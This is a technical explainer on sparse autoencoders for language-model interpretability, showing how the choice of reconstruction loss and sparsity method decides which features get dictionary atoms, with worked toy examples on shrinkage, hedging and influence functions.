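# How the choice of reconstruction objective decides which internal features interpretability tools recover

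## How interpretability tools learn features by reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. The SAE is trained to rebuild the larger model's internal state from a handful of learned directions, without labels or a list of concepts to look for, so it learns whichever directions make the reconstruction accurate. The standard measure of accuracy is squared error, but the method doesn't require it, and a different measure can favour different directions.

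### What there is to reconstruct

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, the activation, which one can treat as a vector $x$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. Most SAE work on transformers, the dominant architecture for language models, takes its activations from the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this stream as a shared channel. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single token, both read from it and add their outputs back to it. Leaving normalisation aside, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

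$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

the token's initial embedding plus everything the blocks have written so far. Since the blocks only ever add, it is reasonable to hope that the result is a sum of meaningful pieces.

Individual neurons are mostly poor candidates for the pieces, even though they are the obvious ones to try. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less promising, because no operation there singles them out.

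The usual alternative is to look for directions in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, and the activation extends further along it when the concept is more strongly present. A direction that the model itself uses this way is a feature. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since researchers have found concepts that no single direction captures.

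A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as assigning features to an overcomplete set of directions, meaning a set with more directions than the space has dimensions. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, but a high-dimensional space has room for many that are nearly so, and the features interfere with each other only slightly if few of them are active on any one token. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but it remains unproven for large language models, and neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature.

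If superposition is right, a dictionary with only $d$ directions is too small, so the SAE learns more directions, or atoms, than the activation has dimensions. With that many atoms, infinitely many combinations reproduce the same activation exactly. Bricken and colleagues describe the task as recovering a high-dimensional vector from a low-dimensional projection, which is possible only because the vector is sparse, with nearly all its entries at zero.

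*Towards Monosemanticity* reports dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms, learned from a layer of 512 neurons. In one dictionary of 4,096 atoms, a single atom tracked Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom was active. No single neuron tracked Arabic script in this way; the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

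### The SAE and its objective

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the activation into a code $z$, a vector with one nonnegative entry per atom, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z = b + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The atoms $d_i$ are the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and $z_i$ is the amount of atom $i$ in the reconstruction of this token. The bias $b$ is a fixed vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, so the atoms only have to represent differences from $b$. Many papers call the atoms "latents" or "features", but calling them "features" blurs the difference between what the SAE learned and what the model uses.

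The residual is what the reconstruction misses, $r = x - \hat{x}$. (It shares a name with the residual stream and nothing else.) Training minimises an average over tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(r)\right] + \text{a sparsity term},$$

where $\rho$ is the reconstruction loss. In the standard objective $\rho(r) = \lVert r \rVert_2^2$, the squared length of the residual.

One of the two common ways to get sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ to the loss. Each unit of code then adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so an atom stays at zero on a token unless using it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the penalty.

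TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the main training loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied it to activations from GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the size of features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this shrinkage and illustrate it with a single atom, a feature of size 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1-z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 1/2$, so the SAE recovers only half the feature's size. For a feature of size $a$, the minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero when $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Squared error with an L1 penalty therefore leaves out sufficiently small features even when an atom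 is available to represent them. TopK has no such threshold, so it is a cleaner setting for studying the effect of the reconstruction loss alone.

The penalty also requires a limit on the length of the atoms. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every code and double every atom, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing every atom at length one, so each code entry is the length of its atom's contribution.

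Related tools use the same kind of objective. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and reconstructs the block's output through a sparse code, with squared error as the loss. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations at several layers from one shared code, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors at those layers.

### How researchers score a dictionary

The simplest score is L0, the average number of atoms active per token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, reports that earlier work found the most interpretable atoms at an L0 between 20 and 200.

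For accuracy, the usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an SAE that answered with the mean every time would score 1. Some papers report the complement, variance explained. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for instance, trained SAEs of up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the company Anthropic. These explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 atoms active on an average token, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

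On a given set of activations, the denominator is constant, so FVU is proportional to squared error. An SAE trained to minimise a different loss is therefore at a disadvantage on this score, and a worse FVU does not by itself show that its atoms are worse.

Researchers also test whether the larger model still works when it uses the SAE's reconstruction. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Delisle and Tan call the rise in prediction loss (cross-entropy) the splice cost. A popular variant, loss recovered, rescales the result so that a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%.

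Gao and colleagues point out that this rescaling makes even a poor reconstruction look good, because zeroing the residual stream does enormous damage. Their largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million atoms, scored 98.2% on this scale. Yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

None of these scores measures whether the atoms match the model's features, and a dictionary could reconstruct activations accurately without matching those features. For example, a dictionary with an unlimited number of atoms, pointing in every direction, could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active atom per token, without explaining anything about the model.

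Less extreme cases occur in practice. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve scores on tests of the atoms themselves. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that nested subsets of its atoms each reconstruct the activation on their own. It was slightly worse at reconstruction but scored higher on five of eight tests.

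Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so tests of feature recovery on real models could be at fault. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Matryoshka SAEs again recovered the features best while explaining comparatively little variance. Reconstruction accuracy and feature recovery can therefore diverge even when the data are built from sparse linear features.

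### Firing rate, size and two kinds of outlier

The two properties of a feature that matter most here are its firing rate $p$, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and its size $a$, the length of its contribution to the activation when it is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each of their synthetic features a firing probability and a distribution of magnitudes. By default, the base firing probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, a factor of 800, while the mean magnitudes range only from 5 to 4. A benchmark with those settings is much more informative about differences in firing rate than about differences in size.

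Firing rates vary a great deal in trained SAEs. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports firing counts across 500,000 samples. A very small number of atoms fired on almost all of them. One atom that fired on only 159 samples (0.03%) was among the easiest to interpret. It marked an elevated hemidiaphragm, which means one half of the diaphragm sits too high. Firing rate and interpretability were not correlated across the dictionary, so a low firing rate is not enough reason to dismiss an atom as noise.

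The word "outlier" refers to two very different things here. One is an outlier in size, called a massive activation, which is an extremely large value in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan summarise earlier findings that these values can be mostly independent of the input, and that they draw attention towards the tokens where they occur. This links them to attention sinks, which are tokens that a model attends to largely regardless of what they mean.

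A rare-concept feature is an outlier in frequency. It fires on few tokens because its concept seldom comes up, as with Arabic script in mostly English text, but its activation may be of ordinary size when it does fire. A loss that gives less weight to very large residuals will therefore affect massive activations without necessarily affecting rare concepts. Whether it is good for a loss to ignore outliers depends on which kind it ignores.

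### Too few atoms for all the features

The choice of loss would matter less if every feature could have its own atom, but current dictionaries seem far from that. A later edition of the Claude 3 Sonnet study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), relates a concept's frequency in the training data to its chance of having a dedicated atom. In all three dictionaries, that chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live atoms (those that ever fire). The dictionary of 34 million atoms had only about 12 million live ones. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live atoms. A dictionary may still capture a concept that has no dedicated atom, since several related atoms can jointly express a concept that none of them represents alone.

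Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple account of why frequency should matter so much. They treat training as a budgeting problem. Let $n_i$ be the number of atoms that go to feature $i$, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss that remains on a token where the feature fires. With $N$ atoms in total, the best dictionary minimises

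$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

Suppose every feature is a single direction of size 1. The first atom for feature $i$ then lowers $L_i$ from 1 to the small sparsity penalty, and further atoms don't lower it any more. The best use of $N$ atoms is therefore to assign one to each of the $N$ most frequent features.

In their model, Michaud and colleagues assume that features are perpendicular and that each atom serves only one feature, and they acknowledge that real features break both assumptions. They also describe how an SAE could use far too many of its atoms on a single feature. Some features may fill a curve or a surface instead of a line, and if such a feature is common, it can keep taking up atoms because each one lowers the loss a little more. In one simulation, 100 million atoms covered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open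 whether this happens in real SAEs.

To see how the choice of loss matters, we drop the assumption that all features have equal size. The penalty for leaving out feature $i$, $L_i(0)$, then depends on its size $a_i$ in a way determined by the reconstruction loss. Under squared error the penalty is $a_i^2$, while under another loss it may grow more slowly, grow faster, or level off. Each loss therefore ranks the same features differently, and with a fixed number of atoms, the lowest-ranked features get none. Given $N$ atoms, which features get one under each loss?

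## How squared error prices a feature

Under squared error, the answer depends on one number per feature: its firing rate times the square of its size. To see why, suppose that each activation is a sum of features whose directions $f_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Feature $i$ has firing rate $p_i$ and size $a_i$. If an SAE reconstructs every feature perfectly except those in some set $M$, the residual on a token is the sum of whichever features in $M$ are active there:

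$$r = \sum_{i \in M} s_i\, a_i f_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if it isn't. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of $r$ is $\sum s_i a_i^2$, and averaging over tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert r\rVert^2 = \sum_{i\in M} p_i a_i^2 .$$

Leaving out feature $i$ therefore adds $p_i a_i^2$ to the loss, regardless of which other features are missing. The best dictionary of $N$ atoms covers the $N$ features for which this amount is largest. If all features have the same size, this gives the ranking by frequency that Michaud and colleagues derived.

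The average squared error from omitting a feature depends more on the feature's size than on how often it fires. Doubling its firing rate doubles the error, but doubling its size quadruples it. A feature ten times larger than another can be a hundred times rarer and still add the same error when omitted.

If a feature's size varies from token to token, $a^2$ stands for the average squared size over the tokens where it is active. Occasional large values weigh heavily in that average. Suppose a feature usually has size 1 but reaches size 10 on 1% of the tokens where it is active. Its average squared size is 1.99, and about half of that comes from the 1% of tokens where it is large.

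*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a related result for an autoencoder that compresses $n$ features into $d$ dimensions. All the features fire at the same rate $p$ and have the same average squared size $\mu_2$, so reconstructing none of them gives a loss of $pn\mu_2$, or $p\mu_2$ per feature. A linear autoencoder can reduce this loss by at most $p\mu_2 d$, which is the loss from omitting $d$ features. A nonlinear autoencoder can reduce it further when features are very sparse, because it can then store many features in overlapping directions.

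The formula for the squared error from missing a feature assumes that features are perpendicular, but not that they fire independently. If two missing features $i$ and $j$ overlap, every token with both active adds another $2a_ia_j(f_i \cdot f_j)$ to the error. In superposition each of these terms should be small, but there are many pairs.

### Three test features

Three invented features show how the formula trades size against frequency.

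| Feature | Firing rate $p$ | Size $a$ | Price $pa^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: common and small | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: rare and large | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.09 |
| C: rare and moderate | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.0004 |

Leaving out A adds nearly the same squared error as leaving out B, although A fires a thousand times as often. C is twice as large as A, but leaving it out adds only 1/250 as much error. To match A, C would have to fire on 2.5% of tokens or have a size of about 32.

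If A, B and C were the only features, a dictionary that left out C would still explain 99.8% of the variance. A researcher looking only at that score would have little reason to suspect that one of the three features was missing. Some real activations also contain dominant components like B, and Delisle and Tan found that reconstructing one of these accurately can hide substantial error in the rest.

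The decoder bias slightly reduces the error from leaving a feature out. When a feature has no atom, the bias can add the feature's average contribution, a vector of length $pa$, on every token, which leaves only the variance, $p(1-p)a^2$, as error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports this in an SAE with one atom and two independent features of size 1. The atom learned one feature. The other fired on 20% of tokens, and the bias learned its direction with a length of 0.2. The correction is negligible for B and C, but it lowers A's error from 0.1 to 0.09, almost equal to B's.

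### What an L1 penalty does to the ranking

The L1 penalty makes small features even cheaper to leave out. Because of shrinkage, a feature of size $a$ gets a code of only $a - \lambda/2$. On a token where it is active, the squared error and the penalty then add up to

$$\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right) = \lambda a - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}.$$

Without the atom the loss would be $a^2$, so the atom saves $a^2 - \lambda a + \lambda^2/4$, which is $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. The price of a feature is therefore

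$$p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } a > \tfrac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the value of representing A falls from 0.1 to 0.025, while B's falls only from 0.09 to 0.087, so B is now clearly the most valuable feature to represent. At $\lambda = 2$, A never fires and its value is zero, below even C's 0.0001. The reconstruction loss is the same throughout, so a comparison between two reconstruction losses can be misleading if the SAEs also differ in their sparsity penalty.

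Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives a recipe with squared error, an L1 penalty and a default $\lambda$ of 5, which makes the threshold $\lambda/2$ equal to 2.5. The recipe first rescales the activations so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so its rescaled activations would have an average length of 48, and the threshold would be about 5% of that. A feature smaller than the threshold would never fire on its own, however common it was.

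Anthropic also reports that, on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active atoms from 82 to 9 and increased the normalised squared error from 0.10 to 0.25. This fits the formula, but we can't tell from these aggregate figures whether the atoms that stopped firing represented small features.

Shrinkage itself is easier to measure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed the factor by which an SAE's reconstructions were too short, and found that it got worse as $\lambda$ increased. Their Gated SAE removed the shrinkage by using one part of the encoder to select the active atoms and another to estimate their amounts, and applying the penalty only to the first part.

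"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" also tests a simpler fix, which freezes the directions of an ordinary SAE and trains only a rescaling and a shift of its codes. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction much less than a Gated SAE did. The paper concludes that most of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from learning better directions. Correcting the codes afterwards is not enough to undo the effects of the penalty.

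### Competition within a token

TopK has no fixed threshold, but it limits how many features it keeps on each token. Suppose A and C both have atoms, both are active on the same token, and $k = 1$. TopK keeps C because C has the larger code. This leaves a squared error of 1, whereas keeping A would leave 4. A is a thousand times more common than C, but that doesn't affect the choice on this token.

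Frequency still matters when the dictionary as a whole is competing for atoms. Under TopK, an atom for feature $i$ saves $a_i^2$ on each token where the feature is active and among the $k$ largest, so its price is

$$a_i^2 \cdot P(\text{feature } i \text{ is active and among the } k \text{ largest}).$$

If A fell outside the top $k$ on half the tokens where it was active, learning it would reduce the squared error by 0.05 instead of 0.1. A small feature that mostly occurs alongside many others could reduce the error by almost nothing, while a feature of the same size and frequency that tends to occur alone would still give the full reduction.

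BatchTopK, a popular variant, pools the codes for a batch of tokens and keeps the largest entries, $k$ per token on average, so small features also compete with large features on other tokens. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how a single fixed cut-off for all atoms replaces the batch rule after training. BatchTopK therefore brings back a minimum size for features, but without L1's shrinkage.

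### Hedging: where a feature without an atom goes

When two features are correlated and only one has an atom, part of the other feature can end up in that atom. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. The discussion so far has left it out by treating a feature without an atom as entirely absent from the dictionary.

Their simplest example has one atom and two perpendicular features of size 1. The second feature, $f_2$, only fires when $f_1$ does, as a feature for poodles might only fire alongside a feature for dogs. On 30% of tokens $f_1$ is active alone, on 10% both are active, and on the rest neither is. The SAE is tied, which means that the encoder and decoder use the same direction, and it has no bias. Write the atom as

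$$d = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2 ,$$

so that $\theta = 0$ is the correct atom for $f_1$. The code is the projection of the activation onto $d$.

When $f_1$ is active alone, the code is $\cos\theta$ and the squared error is $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$. When both features are active, the activation has squared length 2 and the code is $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$. The square of that code is $1 + \sin 2\theta$, which leaves an error of $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average loss is

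$$L(\theta) = 0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

Its derivative, $0.3\sin 2\theta - 0.2\cos 2\theta$, is zero when $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$. The best atom is therefore tilted about 16.8° from $f_1$ towards $f_2$.

The correct atom has a loss of 0.1, and the tilted atom has a loss of about 0.07. The tilt introduces an error of 0.08 on the tokens with $f_1$ alone, which the correct atom reconstructs perfectly, but it cuts the error on the tokens with both features from 1 to 0.45.

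In this example, some tilt always lowers the total loss. Tilting by a small angle $\theta$ (in radians) adds about $0.3\theta^2$ of error but lowers the rest of the loss by about $0.2\theta$. The reduction is larger when $\theta is small enough, because squared error, unlike an unsquared norm, gives small errors almost no penalty.

With other probabilities, the best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2P(\text{both})/P(f_1 \text{ alone})$. If both features are active on 30% of tokens and $f_1$ alone on 10%, the tilt is about 40°, so the atom points almost midway between the two feature directions. The formula also agrees with an SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained with $f_1$ alone active on 20% of tokens and both features on 5%. It predicts that the atom's component along $f_2$ is 0.24 times its component along $f_1$, and they measured about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

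Prices come back in when the features have different sizes. If $f_2$ still fires only when $f_1$ does, the best angle satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_2a_1a_2}{p_1a_1^2 - p_2a_2^2},$$

where the denominator is the difference between the two prices. Suppose A has the only atom, and B fires only on tokens where A is active. B then tilts A's atom by about 15°, even though the two features occur together on only one token in 10,000. If C takes B's place, the tilt is about a tenth of a degree. C has no atom of its own and barely leaves a trace in A's.

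Hedging can also happen when two features are correlated but neither implies the other. When Chanin and colleagues made $f_2$ more likely in the presence of $f_1$, the atom still picked up some of $f_2$ unless the L1 penalty was strong enough. When they made $f_2$ less likely in the presence of $f_1$, the atom picked up a negative amount of $f_2$, and a stronger penalty didn't help. In both cases, giving the SAE a second atom eliminated the hedging.

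Hedging is easy to confuse with feature absorption, in which an atom for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific atom fires in its place. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wider SAEs, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction loss and gets worse in narrower ones. A new reconstruction loss is therefore a more natural remedy for hedging than for absorption.

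### Hedging in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an old atom contains part of a feature that has no atom, giving that feature its own atom should remove that part from the old one. They added 64 atoms to each trained SAE and continued training, and gave copies the same extra training without new atoms. They then measured how far the old atoms had moved along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions to get what they call the hedging degree.

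In tests of SAEs with 128 to 65,536 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much higher in the narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 atoms or fewer. It fell as width increased, but no SAE reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs also seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs, which fits the finding that an L1 penalty can suppress hedging between positively correlated features.

In one example, a single atom added to an SAE with 8,192 atoms learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old atom that lost the most in the new atom's direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel". Links to stylesheets are only one kind of link that uses "rel", so the pair looks much like the toy model's general and specific features.

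This is good evidence that narrow SAEs hedge, but weaker evidence about the largest dictionaries, which have millions of atoms. The hedging degree depends on how many atoms one adds, so its absolute value means little. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one reason SAEs do worse than simple supervised classifiers at detecting concepts, but they did not test this directly.

A wide dictionary can still hedge if too few of its atoms may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active per token, and trained an SAE with 50 atoms but only 5 active per token. Its atoms mixed correlated features. The SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features that was also limited to 5 active atoms.

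When an SAE is allowed too few active atoms, squared error itself favors moving away from the true features, so the bad solution is not just a result of training getting stuck. In a smaller example, an SAE started at the true features and was allowed slightly too few active atoms, and training moved it away from them. The paper also proves that with too few active atoms, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of squared error, meaning some small change to it always lowers the loss.

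Given these results, the usual practice of ranking SAEs by squared error at a given sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that in Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, mixing increases sharply below about 200 active atoms per token. SAEs near that level were also best at detecting known concepts with a few atoms. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active atoms per token.

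### Size and frequency in experiments

The clearest early evidence for the role of size comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024). The paper studies how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is Mary, the indirect object, while John, the repeated name, is the subject.

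In one late attention head, the queries (the vectors that determine where the head attends) contain information about both names. Removing the information about either name changed the model's preference between the two answers by about the same amount. Makelov and colleagues estimated a direction for each name in each role by averaging the activations on the relevant sentences and subtracting the overall mean. The indirect-object directions were slightly longer than the subject directions.

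SAEs trained on these activations often learned an atom for each of the 216 indirect-object names, but never for more than 22 of the subject names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. Both roles use the same names, so a difference in firing rate probably doesn't explain the gap.

To test whether size was responsible, they subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object directions from the activations and trained new SAEs. As the indirect-object features shrank, the SAEs recovered fewer of them and more of the subject features. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the experiment changed feature size directly. A toy model with random directions of matching lengths produced a similar imbalance, but the imbalance shrank and eventually disappeared when they relaxed the standard for a match between an atom and a feature.

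The squared-error formula explains only part of this. It correctly predicts that the smaller features should go without atoms if atoms are scarce, but they were not scarce here. The SAEs had up to 8,192 atoms, and about 500 would have been enough to represent every name in both roles and the order of the names.

The L1 penalty could have magnified the small difference in size, but its threshold alone is unlikely to be why the subject names were hard to find. With $\lambda = 0.8$, for example, features of size 0.6 and 0.5 have prices in the ratio 4 to 1, because both sizes are close to the threshold of 0.4. However, Makelov and colleagues varied the penalty across two orders of magnitude, and the names remained hard to find throughout.

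Some of the spare atoms went to the order of the two names. This feature has only two possible values, yet the SAEs often used ten or more atoms for it. Each fired on a subset of the sentences, and these subsets had no clear meaning. In a toy model with two clusters of points, Makelov and colleagues showed that 1,000 atoms could reach a lower loss than one atom per cluster, at every penalty they tried. So an extra atom for a feature the dictionary already covers can compete with the first atom for a new one.

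Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide later evidence about frequency in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with sizes clustered around 1 and firing rates ranging from about 3 in a million to 6%. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 atoms and the correct average number of active atoms.

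All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. At these firing rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for a little over half of the total variance, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the other features.

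This agrees with the formula, but the sizes were so similar that it mostly tests the role of $p$. The same is true of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*. Neither experiment tests whether a feature like B is as likely to be recovered as a feature like A.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested a version where every feature fired at the same rate, so that leaving out any one feature would add about the same squared error. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on every token, which leaves less room for other solutions. The failures cannot be explained by the missed features having too little effect on squared error, since TopK recovered nearly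 all of the same features.

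## What influence functions say about the pull of one activation

A feature's total effect is the sum of its effects on all the tokens where it fires. But a reconstruction loss acts on one token at a time, and losses differ mainly in how strongly an unusual token can pull on the atoms. The standard measure of this pull is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that studies how unusual data affect estimates.

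### The mean, the median and the Huber estimate

Influence functions are easiest to understand on a simpler problem, which is to summarise many numbers by one typical value $T$. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, defines an M-estimator as the value of $T$ that minimises a total loss $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$. Squared loss gives the mean and absolute loss gives the median. The Huber loss is quadratic up to some distance $k$ and linear beyond it:

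$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases} t^2/2 & \text{if } |t| \le k, \\ k|t| - k^2/2 & \text{if } |t| > k. \end{cases}$$

The derivative of the loss, $\psi = \rho'$, is called the score and measures how hard a point at distance $t$ pulls on $T$. At the best $T$, the pulls from the two sides cancel. For the mean, $\psi(t) = t$, so a point twice as far away pulls twice as hard. For the median, every point pulls with strength 1 at any distance. Under the Huber loss, the pull grows with distance up to $k$ and then stays constant.

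Frank Hampel developed the influence function in a doctoral thesis in 1968. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Suppose the data have distribution $F$, and replace a small share $\varepsilon$ of them with copies of a single value $x$. The influence of $x$ is how far the estimate moves per unit of $\varepsilon$:

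$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta_x$ is the distribution with all its mass at $x$. For an M-estimator with a smooth score this works out to

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\psi(x - T)}{\mathbb{E}[\psi'(X - T)]} .$$

Only the numerator depends on $x$, so the influence function has the same shape as the score. (The median's score jumps at zero, and its denominator is twice the density of the data at the median.)

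For data from a standard normal distribution, the three estimates compare as follows. The Huber estimate uses $k = 1.345$, a common choice.

| Estimate | Influence of a point at $x$ | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $x$ | infinite | 0 |
| Median | 1.25 or −1.25, depending on the side | 1.25 | 1/2 |
| Huber | $1.22x$, levelling off at ±1.64 | 1.64 | 1/2 |

Gross-error sensitivity is the largest influence any single point can have on an estimate. If 0.1% of the data sit at 1,000, the mean moves by 1, the median by about 0.00125 and the Huber estimate by about 0.0016. Moving those points to a million would raise the mean's shift to 1,000 and leave the other two shifts unchanged.

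The breakdown point is a separate measure, the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can move the mean any distance. The median and the Huber estimate stay bounded until about half the data are bad, because until then the good points can offset the pull of the bad ones.

Limiting influence makes estimates somewhat less precise when the data are clean. Loh shows that the average squared influence gives the variance of the estimate in large samples. The median therefore needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise on normal data. Öllerer, Croux and Alfons (2015), in *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators*, put the efficiency of the Huber loss at $k = 1.345$ at 95%, so it needs only about 5% more observations than the mean. No M-estimator with the same gross-error sensitivity has a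 lower variance on normal data than the Huber estimate, which largely explains its popularity.

Machine learning researchers may know influence functions from a different use. Fisher and Kennedy (2019), in *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions*, cite Koh and Liang (2017), who compare how individual training examples affect a model's predictions to find out what information contributed to each one. The derivative is the same for a dictionary, but the estimate is the set of atoms and the data are activations. The aim is to learn how an activation's pull depends on its size and direction, without tracing anything back to the language model's training text.

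### From one number to a dictionary

To carry the idea over to an SAE, hold the codes fixed for the moment and move atom $d_j$ by a small vector $\delta$. The reconstruction of a token then moves by $z_j\delta$, and the squared length of the residual falls by about $2z_j(r \cdot \delta)$. The unsquared length falls by about $z_j(r \cdot \delta)/\lVert r\rVert$. Leaving out the constant 2, the scores for atom $j$ are therefore

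$$\text{squared error: } z_j\, r, \qquad\qquad \text{unsquared norm: } z_j\, \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Each score vector points towards what the SAE failed to reconstruct on this token. If the atoms have a fixed length, only the score's component perpendicular to $d_j$ matters, since the rest would change the atom's length.

The length of the score is the strength of the pull. Four tokens show how it depends on the code and the residual:

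| Code $z_j$ | Length of residual | Pull under squared error | Pull under unsquared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The unsquared norm removes the effect of a large residual but not the effect of a large code. Statisticians call the effect of a large code leverage. Turning an atom slightly shifts each token's reconstruction in proportion to the token's code on that atom, so the shift is a hundred times as large for a code of 100 as for a code of 1.

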